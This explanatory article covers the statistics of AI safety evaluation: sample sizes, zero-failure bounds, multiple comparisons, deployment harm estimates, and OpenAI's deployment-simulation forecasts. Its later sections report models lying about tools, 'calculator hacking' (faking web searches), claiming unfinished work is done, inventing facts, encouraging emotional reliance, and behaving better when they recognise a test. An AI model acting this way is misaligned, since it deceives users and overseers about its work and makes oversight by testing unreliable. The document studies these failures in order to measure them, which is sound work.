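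The last row uses 18.9%, the share of prompts on which two runs of Kaya's unchanged Llama model disagreed after a compliant opening. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable word, would remove much of that variation, but Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature for this purpose. If users get randomly sampled replies, a test without sampling doesn't measure the product they use. Miller recommends drawing several answers to each question instead.

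The formula also assumes that the candidate is exactly as safe as the old version. If it is 0.05 points worse and the margin is 0.1 points, half the margin is left, so the test needs four times as many prompts, or about 124,000. The approximation is unreliable when it implies only a few flips.

By the same arithmetic, Kadadekar's minimum detectable effect of 4.7 points looks too high. With ten flips among the 1,000 prompts in a condition, a paired test could detect an effect as small as about 0.9 points. Kadadekar may have calculated the figure as if the two sets of answers were unrelated, which would help to explain how the paper can report both no overall effect and a split of 28 to 3.

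Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 questions and removed those whose result never changed. This nearly halved the test and kept 86% of the flips that a 4-bit copy produced. The method suits compression, where most flips come from near-ties. It is riskier for a newly trained model, which may fail on prompts that its predecessor refused every time. Those prompts should include requests for nerve agents, which a safety test needs to keep.

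### When the test finds no failures

If a model gives an unsafe response with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* safe responses in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. To bound a failure rate below one in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 trials with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number as 299,572.

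*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, and credits Littlewood and Strigini (1993) with the point that proving very small failure rates by testing takes very many trials. Public safety tests are far too small to prove such rates. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, which has 520 requests, can at best show that a failure rate is below 0.57%, or one in 174. If the invented test with 1,000 requests for a nerve agent had found no failures, the bound would be 0.3%, which still allows for the eleven recipes a year.

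If one trial fails, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000 to bound the failure rate below one in 100,000. If the grader catches only 80% of unsafe responses, 300,000 trials with no flagged failures bound the true rate at 1.25 in 100,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for grader errors by adjusting the pass mark based on the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates.

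A developer can apply the rule to a comparison of two versions by counting only new unsafe responses. If no response changes from safe to unsafe across 31,000 paired prompts, the gross rate of new failures is below about 0.01%. A single such change, even a harmless one caused by rounding, raises that bound by more than half.

The textbook confidence interval doesn't work when a test finds no failures. It estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so both are zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the interval is also too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson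 interval, which still works when the observed rate is near zero.

### Prompts that resemble each other

These calculations apply to independent trials, but the trials in a safety test are rarely independent. Testers usually write a few templates, such as "You are a novelist whose character needs to...", and fill each with many different requests. A model that isn't fooled by one version of a template probably won't be fooled by the others.

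A standard correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A run of 300,000 prompts with no failures then gives about as much information as 88,000 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 3.4 in 100,000. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the rule of three gives only a rough guide, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

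Kaplan asked 60 questions about a model's attitudes, each in six wordings, and treated each question with all its wordings as one independent unit. To calculate the uncertainty, Kaplan repeatedly drew whole questions at random. *Stateful CARS* (2026) did the same for an agent that attempted 15 tasks in six variants. Even with 90 runs, the study couldn't rule out a worsening as large as its 10-point margin in four of the six variants.

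Sampling the same prompt repeatedly creates a similar problem. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. A user's risk depends on how many of those responses were this harmful, which the card doesn't report.

### Many categories, many candidates and repeated looks

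A developer who checks 20 categories of harm for significant worsening, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers two corrections. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The library applies them to every comparison, so a developer can't correct for only the comparisons they chose to report.

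Such corrections are dangerous if the developer releases a model whenever no test finds significant harm, because they make harm harder to detect. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the candidate model was 2.2 points worse in one category, just beyond the 2-point tolerance. Under this release rule, the candidate was approved 92.7% of the time when one category was tested and 99.7% of the time when 32 were. When it instead had to pass a non-inferiority test in every category, it was approved less than 3% of the time in both cases. These mistaken approvals would have done little damage because the candidate barely exceeded the tolerance, but the corrections also make larger regressions easier to miss.

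A rule that requires a pass in every category needs no correction for testing many categories, because an unsafe candidate would have to pass a category in which it is unsafe, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a good candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent categories passes all of them only about 1% of the time. Raising that to about 80% requires a 99% chance of passing each category, which takes about 79,000 prompts per category instead of 31,000, or nearly 1.6 million in total.

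The requirement also applies to published claims that a model has improved in two ways at once. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) examined the claim that OpenAI's o1 was better than existing models both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. It estimated from a published chart that o1 handled 274 of 313 jailbreaks correctly, compared with 247 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 232 of 250 harmless requests, compared with 222. Treating the two models' results as independent samples gives p-values of about 0.004 and 0.12, so these public tests support only the claim about jailbreaks. The paper accepts both claims because OpenAI also had larger internal tests.

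Bounds from clean tests need a similar allowance. After *n* clean trials in each of the 20 categories, the developer can say with 95% confidence that every category's rate is below about 6/*n*, instead of the 3/*n* that applies to a single category. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds for the related problem of outcomes that have never appeared in a sample.

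*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) searched about 700,000 samples for new types of failure. The rule of three would put the rate of any type that never appeared below 0.0004%. The paper claims to rule out only types with rates above about 0.003%, because it assumes that its search would reliably find a type only after ten occurrences, and it allows for up to ten new types. A type with a rate of 0.003% would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only one search in 200.

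Testing many candidates on the same prompts also makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance. Releasing any that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% equally among the candidates cut this to 3.0%. A developer can also use development data to choose one candidate, then test it once on fresh prompts. If it fails and the developer repairs it, the repaired version needs new prompts too.

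Checking results while a test is still running creates the same risk. With five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. In a non-inferiority test, a team that adds prompts after each failure and stops at the first pass will approve too many bad candidates. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing trained agents, suggests collecting more data only while a pass still looks possible. This is safe if the team can stop early only to give up on the candidate. If it can also stop early to approve, it must plan the looks in advance and divide the 5% error rate among them.

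Small harmful changes can add up over successive releases. Ten versions in a row could each pass with a worsening just under 0.1 points, leaving the tenth almost a full point worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every version with a fixed reference, or limiting the total worsening across all releases.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the candidate is worse, which is closer to what the person approving a release wants to know. It starts with a *prior*, which describes what the evaluators believed before the test, and updates it with the results.

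In the invented nerve-agent test, only the candidate gave usable recipes, so all three flips were towards unsafe. If the evaluators start by treating every share of flips towards unsafe, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, then after these three flips there is a 94% probability that flips towards unsafe are more common than flips towards safe. If they start with the equivalent of 18 earlier flips, nine in each direction, the probability is 74%. Neither figure measures how much worse the candidate is. To estimate that, the evaluators would also need a prior for the flip rate.

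The Bayesian bound is almost the same as the rule of three when there are no failures and no prior opinion about the failure rate, but the two differ when the prior contains real information. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) allows evaluators to reuse earlier evidence "when justified". If they counted 300,000 clean trials of the old version as evidence about the candidate, 1,000 clean trials of the candidate would appear to bound its failure rate below one in 100,000. Nearly all of that confidence would come from assuming that the two versions behave alike, which is what the test was supposed to check.

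*Don't Pass@k* also proposes declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. This is a cautious way to rank models, but it works poorly for approving a release because wide intervals overlap easily, even when one model is worse. A Bayesian release rule should instead require a high probability that any worsening is smaller than the margin.

Bayesian methods can also make testing more efficient. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that updates its estimates after every response and next tests the prompt with the least certain outcome. Adapting the test this way doesn't invalidate the probabilities, provided the statistical model and the prior are right. Evaluators should still simulate the whole procedure to see how often it would approve a bad candidate, because stopping as soon as the probability looks good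 can raise that error rate.

Kaur relates the release decision to the evaluators' prior beliefs. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluators initially think the failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 20,000. They would need 92,097 trials without a failure to justify a release. If they initially think the higher rate is one-tenth as likely as the lower one, 46,049 are enough. The evaluators therefore have to specify the two rates, the initial odds and how much worse one mistake is than the other, and they should write these down before they see the results.

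## How many extra harmful responses would the change cause in use?

A rise of 0.03 percentage points in a model's failure rate on harmful requests could give users three more unsafe responses a day, or three thousand. The number depends on how often people make such requests and on what else could stop the response. A developer can estimate it by multiplying four factors:

extra unsafe responses = traffic × base rate × change in failure rate × share that passes the other safeguards

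*Traffic* is the number of messages the service handles in a given period. The developer can count them in its server logs, while outsiders depend on occasional announcements. If people can download the model's weights, nobody knows the traffic, because the copies run on private machines.

The *base rate* is much less certain. A developer usually estimates it by running a classifier over a sample of conversations, and the sample may leave out the people most likely to make harmful requests. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI sampled ChatGPT conversations only from users who let the company use their data, and it left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone planning a crime may well prefer a temporary chat, so a base rate estimated from the remaining conversations could be too low.

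The *change in failure rate* comes from a paired test of the old version and the candidate. As the earlier calculations showed, a test of ordinary size may not show whether a small change is a rise or a fall.

The last factor covers safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that checks each reply and blocks unsafe ones. If the filter blocks 90% of unsafe replies, the factor is 0.1. The developer knows the filter's average performance from its own tests, but the filter may miss more of the new failures, because a request ambiguous enough to tip the model from refusing to answering may also be ambiguous to the filter. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave the filter out, which makes the factor 1.

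### A worked example

Take an imaginary chat service with the following inputs, all of which are assumptions:

- The service handles 1 billion messages a day.
- Harmful requests make up 0.1% of them.
- The candidate's safety label differs from the old version's on 0.16% of those requests, which is Kadadekar's estimate for batching after human review.
- Out of every 44 flips, 26 go towards unsafe and 18 towards safe, as in the same study.
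- There is no filter.

The service then receives 1 million harmful requests a day, and 1,600 of the responses flip between safe and unsafe. About 945 go from safe to unsafe, and 655 go from unsafe to safe. The net increase is about 290 unsafe responses a day, or 106,000 a year.

The split comes from the automated grader's flips, but the 0.16% comes from the human review, so the genuine flips may have split differently. With only 44 flips, the true share that went from safe to unsafe could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%. On the imaginary service, that would mean a net change of between 180 fewer and 710 more unsafe responses a day. The gross number of new unsafe responses varies less, from 710 to 1,160 a day.

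The base rate matters even more. The table varies it while keeping everything else the same, and adds a filter that stops 90% of unsafe responses. The last column assumes that the old version already fails on 2% of harmful requests. (All figures are rounded.)

| Base rate | New unsafe responses a day | Removed | Net | Net with filter | Existing unsafe responses, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
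| 0.01% | 95 | 65 | 29 | 3 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 945 | 655 | 290 | 29 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 9,450 | 6,550 | 2,900 | 290 | 200,000 |

The net increase ranges from 3 to 2,900 a day, although the model and the test result are the same throughout. If the filter caught half of the new failures instead of 90%, each figure in the "Net with filter" column would be five times as high.

In every row, the net increase is about 1.5% of the existing failures. This ratio doesn't depend on the traffic, the base rate, or a filter that catches old and new failures equally well, so a developer can say how much worse the candidate is in relative terms without knowing any of these factors. But the ratio makes a change to a bad model look small. If the old version had failed on only 0.1% of harmful requests, the same 290 extra responses would be a 29% increase.

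### Should the removed failures count?

Subtracting 655 from 945 means treating the people harmed and the people spared as interchangeable, which is close to right for batching. Whether a borderline request gets a safe or unsafe answer depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Nobody can predict which users will get the unsafe answers, so each user's risk rises only by the net amount.

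Retraining can raise the risk for some users while lowering it for others. Suppose a candidate model gives 945 more unsafe answers a day to teenagers who ask about extreme dieting, and 655 fewer to adults who ask for help with insurance fraud. The improvement for the adults doesn't offset the teenagers' added risk. The developer should calculate the net change separately for each group of users and each kind of harm, because a single total of 290 more unsafe answers would hide both changes.

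If the candidate gives someone suicide instructions that the old version would have refused to give, the release has harmed that person, even if someone else got a safer response. One could therefore argue for always counting the gross change, but it is almost never zero. Kaya's unchanged Llama model disagreed with itself on 18.9% of prompts, so by the gross count even re-releasing the same model would harm a great many people.

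The gross count works better as a warning sign. If the candidate has clearly more new failures than a second run of the old version, or if its failures share a topic, language or type of user, they are worth investigating even when the net change is zero.

### Why results on hard prompts can't be multiplied by traffic

Safety tests concentrate on prompts that models handle badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built its mental-health tests around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

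*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* shows how far apart the two can be. It gives GPT-5.4's results on a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, alongside the rate of unsafe replies in ordinary ChatGPT use after release:

| Category | Unsafe on hard prompts | Unsafe in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
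| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

Multiplying the test result of 21.0% for harassment by a billion messages would predict 210 million harassing replies a day. The rate measured in use implies about 634,000, or 330 times fewer. For non-violent wrongdoing, the same method predicts none, but the rate measured in use implies 114,000. No fixed conversion factor would correct these predictions, because the model did worse on violence than on sexual content in the test but produced eight times as much unsafe sexual content as unsafe violent content in use.

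The rate of harmful responses on hard prompts can even move in the opposite direction from the rate in use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, unsafe sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the hard prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies in use.

The base rate in the formula only partly solves this problem. If a test contains elaborate jailbreaks, the right base rate is the share of traffic made up of equally elaborate jailbreaks, not all harmful requests, and developers rarely know that share. The worked example has the same flaw, because Kadadekar's flip rate comes from test prompts. Most real requests may be further from the border between refusing and answering than the test prompts, in which case fewer than 0.16% would flip.

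Relative changes carry over from tests to real use somewhat better, but not reliably. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an updated GPT-5 with the version from two months earlier. On more than 1,000 hard mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the two figures were 94% and 80%. For suicide and self-harm they were close, at 61% and 65%, although the figure for real traffic also reflects additional safeguards.

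The measured rates in the table provide a rough check on the worked example, in which existing failures come to 2 per 100,000 messages (2% of 0.1%). All the measured rates are higher, even though each covers only one category, so the example probably understates the number of unsafe replies on a service as large as ChatGPT. However, many of those replies would be much milder than the word "harmful" suggests.

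### Published base rates and traffic

Developers have published few base rates, and the best-known ones concern users in distress rather than users with bad intentions. OpenAI gave its figures in October 2025. It wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and searched ChatGPT traffic for conversations that matched:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
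|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added up. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and says they may change significantly. False alarms can distort these counts, as they can counts of rare flips.

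The failure rate in these conversations is uncertain too. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into numbers of users. Of 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 might show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.2 million might show signs of suicidal intent. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, so the same shares would give 840,000 and 1.8 million.

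*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined how often Claude might distort users' beliefs or take over their value judgements and personal decisions. It used 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

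The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or making up information. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this severe risk of distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief. They regard this as a lower bound because many users never come back to report what happened.

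Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a set of conversations that people had also labelled. But one level can be the difference between moderate and severe, so the count of severe cases could still be very inaccurate. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any measure.

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% belong in different places in the formula. OpenAI's figure describes the users, so it is a base rate that a developer still has to multiply by the rate of bad responses. Anthropic's figure describes what the chatbot did, so it already includes the failures, and multiplying it by a failure rate would count them twice. Neither figure gives the base rate of requests for weapons or other criminal help.

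The most useful public figure for traffic is from mid-2025. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which draws on an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that over 700 million weekly users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. If each user sends as many messages as in mid-2025, the total is about 4.3 billion a day. It could be higher, since people use the service more often over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

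Other companies' user counts are harder to compare. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, Google counts a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta counted more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. A monthly count includes someone who asks one question a month, but most weekly counts don't. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, without separating individuals from businesses.

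Base rates can also go out of date as a model's users change. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that people over 35 now account for a 5% higher share of messages than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks what people use ChatGPT for, but it covers only individual accounts, not business customers or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A base rate from a sample like that would not apply to a model that mostly serves businesses.

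### Messages, conversations, users or tasks

The base rate, the failure rate and the traffic must all use the same unit. OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal intent is a share of users, so multiplying it by 2.5 billion daily messages would wrongly give 3.75 million messages a day, three times the 1.25 million calculated from the share of messages.

Counting messages makes sense when a single reply can do the damage, as with a recipe for a poison, but it works badly when harm builds up over a conversation. Sharma and colleagues describe groups of conversations in which the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Each reply might look only slightly too agreeable on its own. The graders in OpenAI's deployment study labelled only the last reply in each sample, so they could easily miss such a pattern. A developer who worries about it should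 count conversations.

Even when unsafe replies are rare, a substantial share of conversations can contain one. If 0.1% of replies are unsafe and failures are independent, a conversation with 40 replies has about a 4% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. The chance is lower if failures cluster in a few conversations. When one user resends a refused request ten times, the number of messages rises by ten while the number of users stays the same.

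The message count is almost useless for estimating harm from agents, which carry out tasks rather than just reply. A typical coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as editing a file or running a program, after a single instruction. If an agent makes 200 calls per task and one call in 100,000 does something harmful, about 0.2% of tasks go wrong. On a service with a million tasks a day, that is 2,000 harmful actions a day, whereas a developer who mistook the rate per call for a rate per instruction would expect ten.

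Some agents don't wait for an instruction. OpenAI's dots, introduced in September 2026, run continuously and monitor a user's email and calendar for changes. For these agents, a developer could count actions or hours of operation instead.

### Who is exposed

Risk can be concentrated in a small group of users, which an average over all users doesn't show. OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania, combined with the mid-2025 traffic, suggest that about 490,000 users who show signs of these conditions send 1.75 million of the relevant messages each week. If a candidate gave bad responses to an extra 0.2% of those messages, there would be 3,500 more bad responses a week. That is one for every 200,000 of the 700 million total users, but one for every 140 users who show these signs.

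The risk also varies by topic. In Anthropic's data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% for software development. Since software made up about 40% of the conversations, a model that became worse only at relationship advice could still look nearly unchanged on average. A developer can avoid this by applying the formula to each topic separately.

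Minors are harder to account for because companies often don't know which users are minors. The age breakdown in OpenAI's usage data covers only users who chose to report their age. To estimate how many extra unsafe responses would go to minors, a developer has to guess how many of its users are minors and how often they ask about the subject in question.

With agents, exposure depends on what the user has connected. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that dots can connect to more than 10,000 services and use saved passwords to sign in to websites. Someone who gives an agent access to their email, files and shopping accounts can be harmed in far more ways than someone who asks it for restaurant suggestions, though each counts as one user. OpenAI requires the user to confirm every payment, and the formula should count this confirmation as one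 of the other safeguards. How many bad purchases it would stop depends on how carefully people read what they approve.

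## Can the rate in use be estimated before release?

A developer that already runs a chatbot has millions of real prompts from its users, so it doesn't have to rely on a list of test prompts. It can take a sample of past conversations, have the unreleased model write the next reply in each, and count the bad replies. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. The sample contains harmful requests in roughly their natural proportion, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the base rate separately. OpenAI's published forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, which is accurate enough to detect many large changes but much too coarse to detect a change of one or two percent.

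### How the simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the procedure. For GPT-5.4, the successor to GPT-5.2, it goes like this:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from past conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
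3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. OpenAI fixes the grader's instructions and counts the bad replies of each kind. If 16 in every 100,000 replies help with a violent crime, the forecast is 16 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

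Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but a good match doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If it misses half of the unsafe replies both times, the forecast will match the rate measured after release, and both will be half the true rate. In the system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI notes that these estimates cover only the model itself, without filters or other safeguards.

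The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. It tracked eleven kinds of banned content, such as harassment, and nine other unwanted behaviours, such as making up facts or claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the study made forecasts for the three later releases in each of the 20 categories, 60 in all.

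OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it seems. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that predicts far more made-up facts than self-harm will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

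Six of the 20 categories show how mixed the results were (rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
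| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation had indicated. The forecast for emotional reliance erred in the unsafe direction. It indicated a slight improvement, but the rate in use rose to two and a half times its previous level.

OpenAI had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than assuming that nothing changes. The results did not support this (p = 0.66), and the forecasts from before the release did no better (p = 0.64).

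The April forecasts had at first produced a more promising 0.20. The team then found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. OpenAI published the correction along with the earlier figures. It also corrected an error in the comparison with tests built from difficult prompts. The simulation still did better than those tests (p = 0.047), but OpenAI no longer counts that as a confirmed prediction because the team had already seen the outcomes.

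The simulation was better than the tests built from difficult prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, but only when the change was large. In the nine categories that had both kinds of test, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases over the three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation's one miss was unsafe sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of a third and the rate rose by two thirds. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the difficult prompts nine, neither clearly better than chance.

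The figure of 12 out of 13 depends on hindsight, because before a release a developer has only the forecast and doesn't know which rates will change by 1.5 times. By the paper's rounded figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. It got the direction right in ten of those 12, and in seven the rate did change by at least 1.5 times. A forecast of a large rise is therefore a good reason to investigate before release, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, as the emotional reliance result shows.

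### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for information. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI later ran its automated audit on a simulation of that release and concluded that the audit would have found the problem before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

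For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change would have given an estimate of 11.0, about a third of the actual rate.

Such an error can arise in two ways. The simulated conditions may differ from those in the real product, for instance because a tool returns different results, or users may ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one. OpenAI separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again on conversations that users had already had with it. Because those users' requests were made to GPT-5.4, any remaining difference from the real rate must come from the simulated conditions (the environment error) or from chance. The difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on these conversations and on those with the old model shows the effect of the shift in traffic.

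Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect copy of the real conditions, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This remaining error multiplies with the error from the environment, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast. OpenAI suspects that the main cause was its use of different software to generate the simulated replies, and says it has since fixed this. That explanation is plausible because the behaviour depends on a tool, but the next few forecasts will give better evidence of whether the fix worked.

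Traffic shift may be harder to remove. The study sampled from long periods, and OpenAI later concluded that more recent conversations might have worked better. Even last week's conversations can't include requests that people will make only after a new feature exists.

### Why small changes disappear

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. An error that large would hide the effect of batching on the imaginary service with a billion messages a day, where unsafe responses rose by only about 1.5%.

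Even with a perfect simulation, a developer would have to replay about 118 million messages with both versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in the batching example. This figure comes from the sample-size formula for paired tests, using the example's 1.6 flips per million messages and net increase of 0.29 per million.

A developer could replay fewer requests by using a classifier to find the harmful ones, which make up 0.1% of the imaginary traffic, and replaying only those. It would then need about 118,000 harmful requests, which the service receives in less than three hours. This would miss failures on requests that the classifier classified as harmless, so the developer would also have to replay a sample of those. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests a similar approach for rare failures, in which evaluators oversample risky conversations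 and then correct for the oversampling.

The rate in use also changes over time. In the typical category, it varied more from week to week under one model than it did from one model to the next. The difference between models was larger only in the categories that changed most. Some of the weekly variation came from updates to the system prompt and other adjustments rather than from changes in what users ask. Even so, a developer who sees a failure rate rise by 20% in the week after a release can't assume that the new model caused it.

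Some failures are too rare for the simulation to find. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the limit was higher, at the 0.003% mentioned earlier. With 4.3 billion daily messages, a new kind of failure just below that limit could occur about 120,000 times a day.

### Does comparing two models cancel the error?

A developer deciding on a release mainly wants to know whether the candidate is worse than the old model. If the simulation gives half the true rate for both, the ratio between them will still be right. OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of whether simulated ratios are accurate, because the paper gives two simulated rates for each category and release, which appear to be the old and new models' rates on the same conversations.

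For harassment, the simulation estimated rates of 34.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 and 29.2 for GPT-5.2, about half the actual rates of 70.4 and 56.0. It predicted the change between the two models more accurately, with a simulated fall of 15% compared with a real fall of 20%.

For self-harm, comparing the two models made the estimate worse. The simulated rate fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. If the simulation had about 200,000 replies, a rate of 1.3 represents only two or three of them, and a few more would have changed the simulated rate substantially.

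Across all 27 pairs of rates, the ratio had a median error of about 1.42, compared with 1.55 for the new model's rate alone. The ratio was closer to the truth in only about half the cases. Assuming no change (a ratio of one) for every pair would have given a median error of 1.47.

This disappointing result doesn't show that the idea is wrong. The test compares a ratio of two simulated rates with a ratio of two real ones, each with its own chance error. If each of the four counts were about 20, chance alone would typically produce an error of a factor of about 1.35. A much larger simulation might therefore show that the shared errors cancel. Until someone runs one, a developer shouldn't assume that a small simulated difference is reliable just because both models answered the same prompts.

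### When the model recognises a test

Forecasts will be too low if the model notices that the simulation is a test and behaves better as a result. OpenAI says this *evaluation awareness* has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, since most of them don't look like tests.

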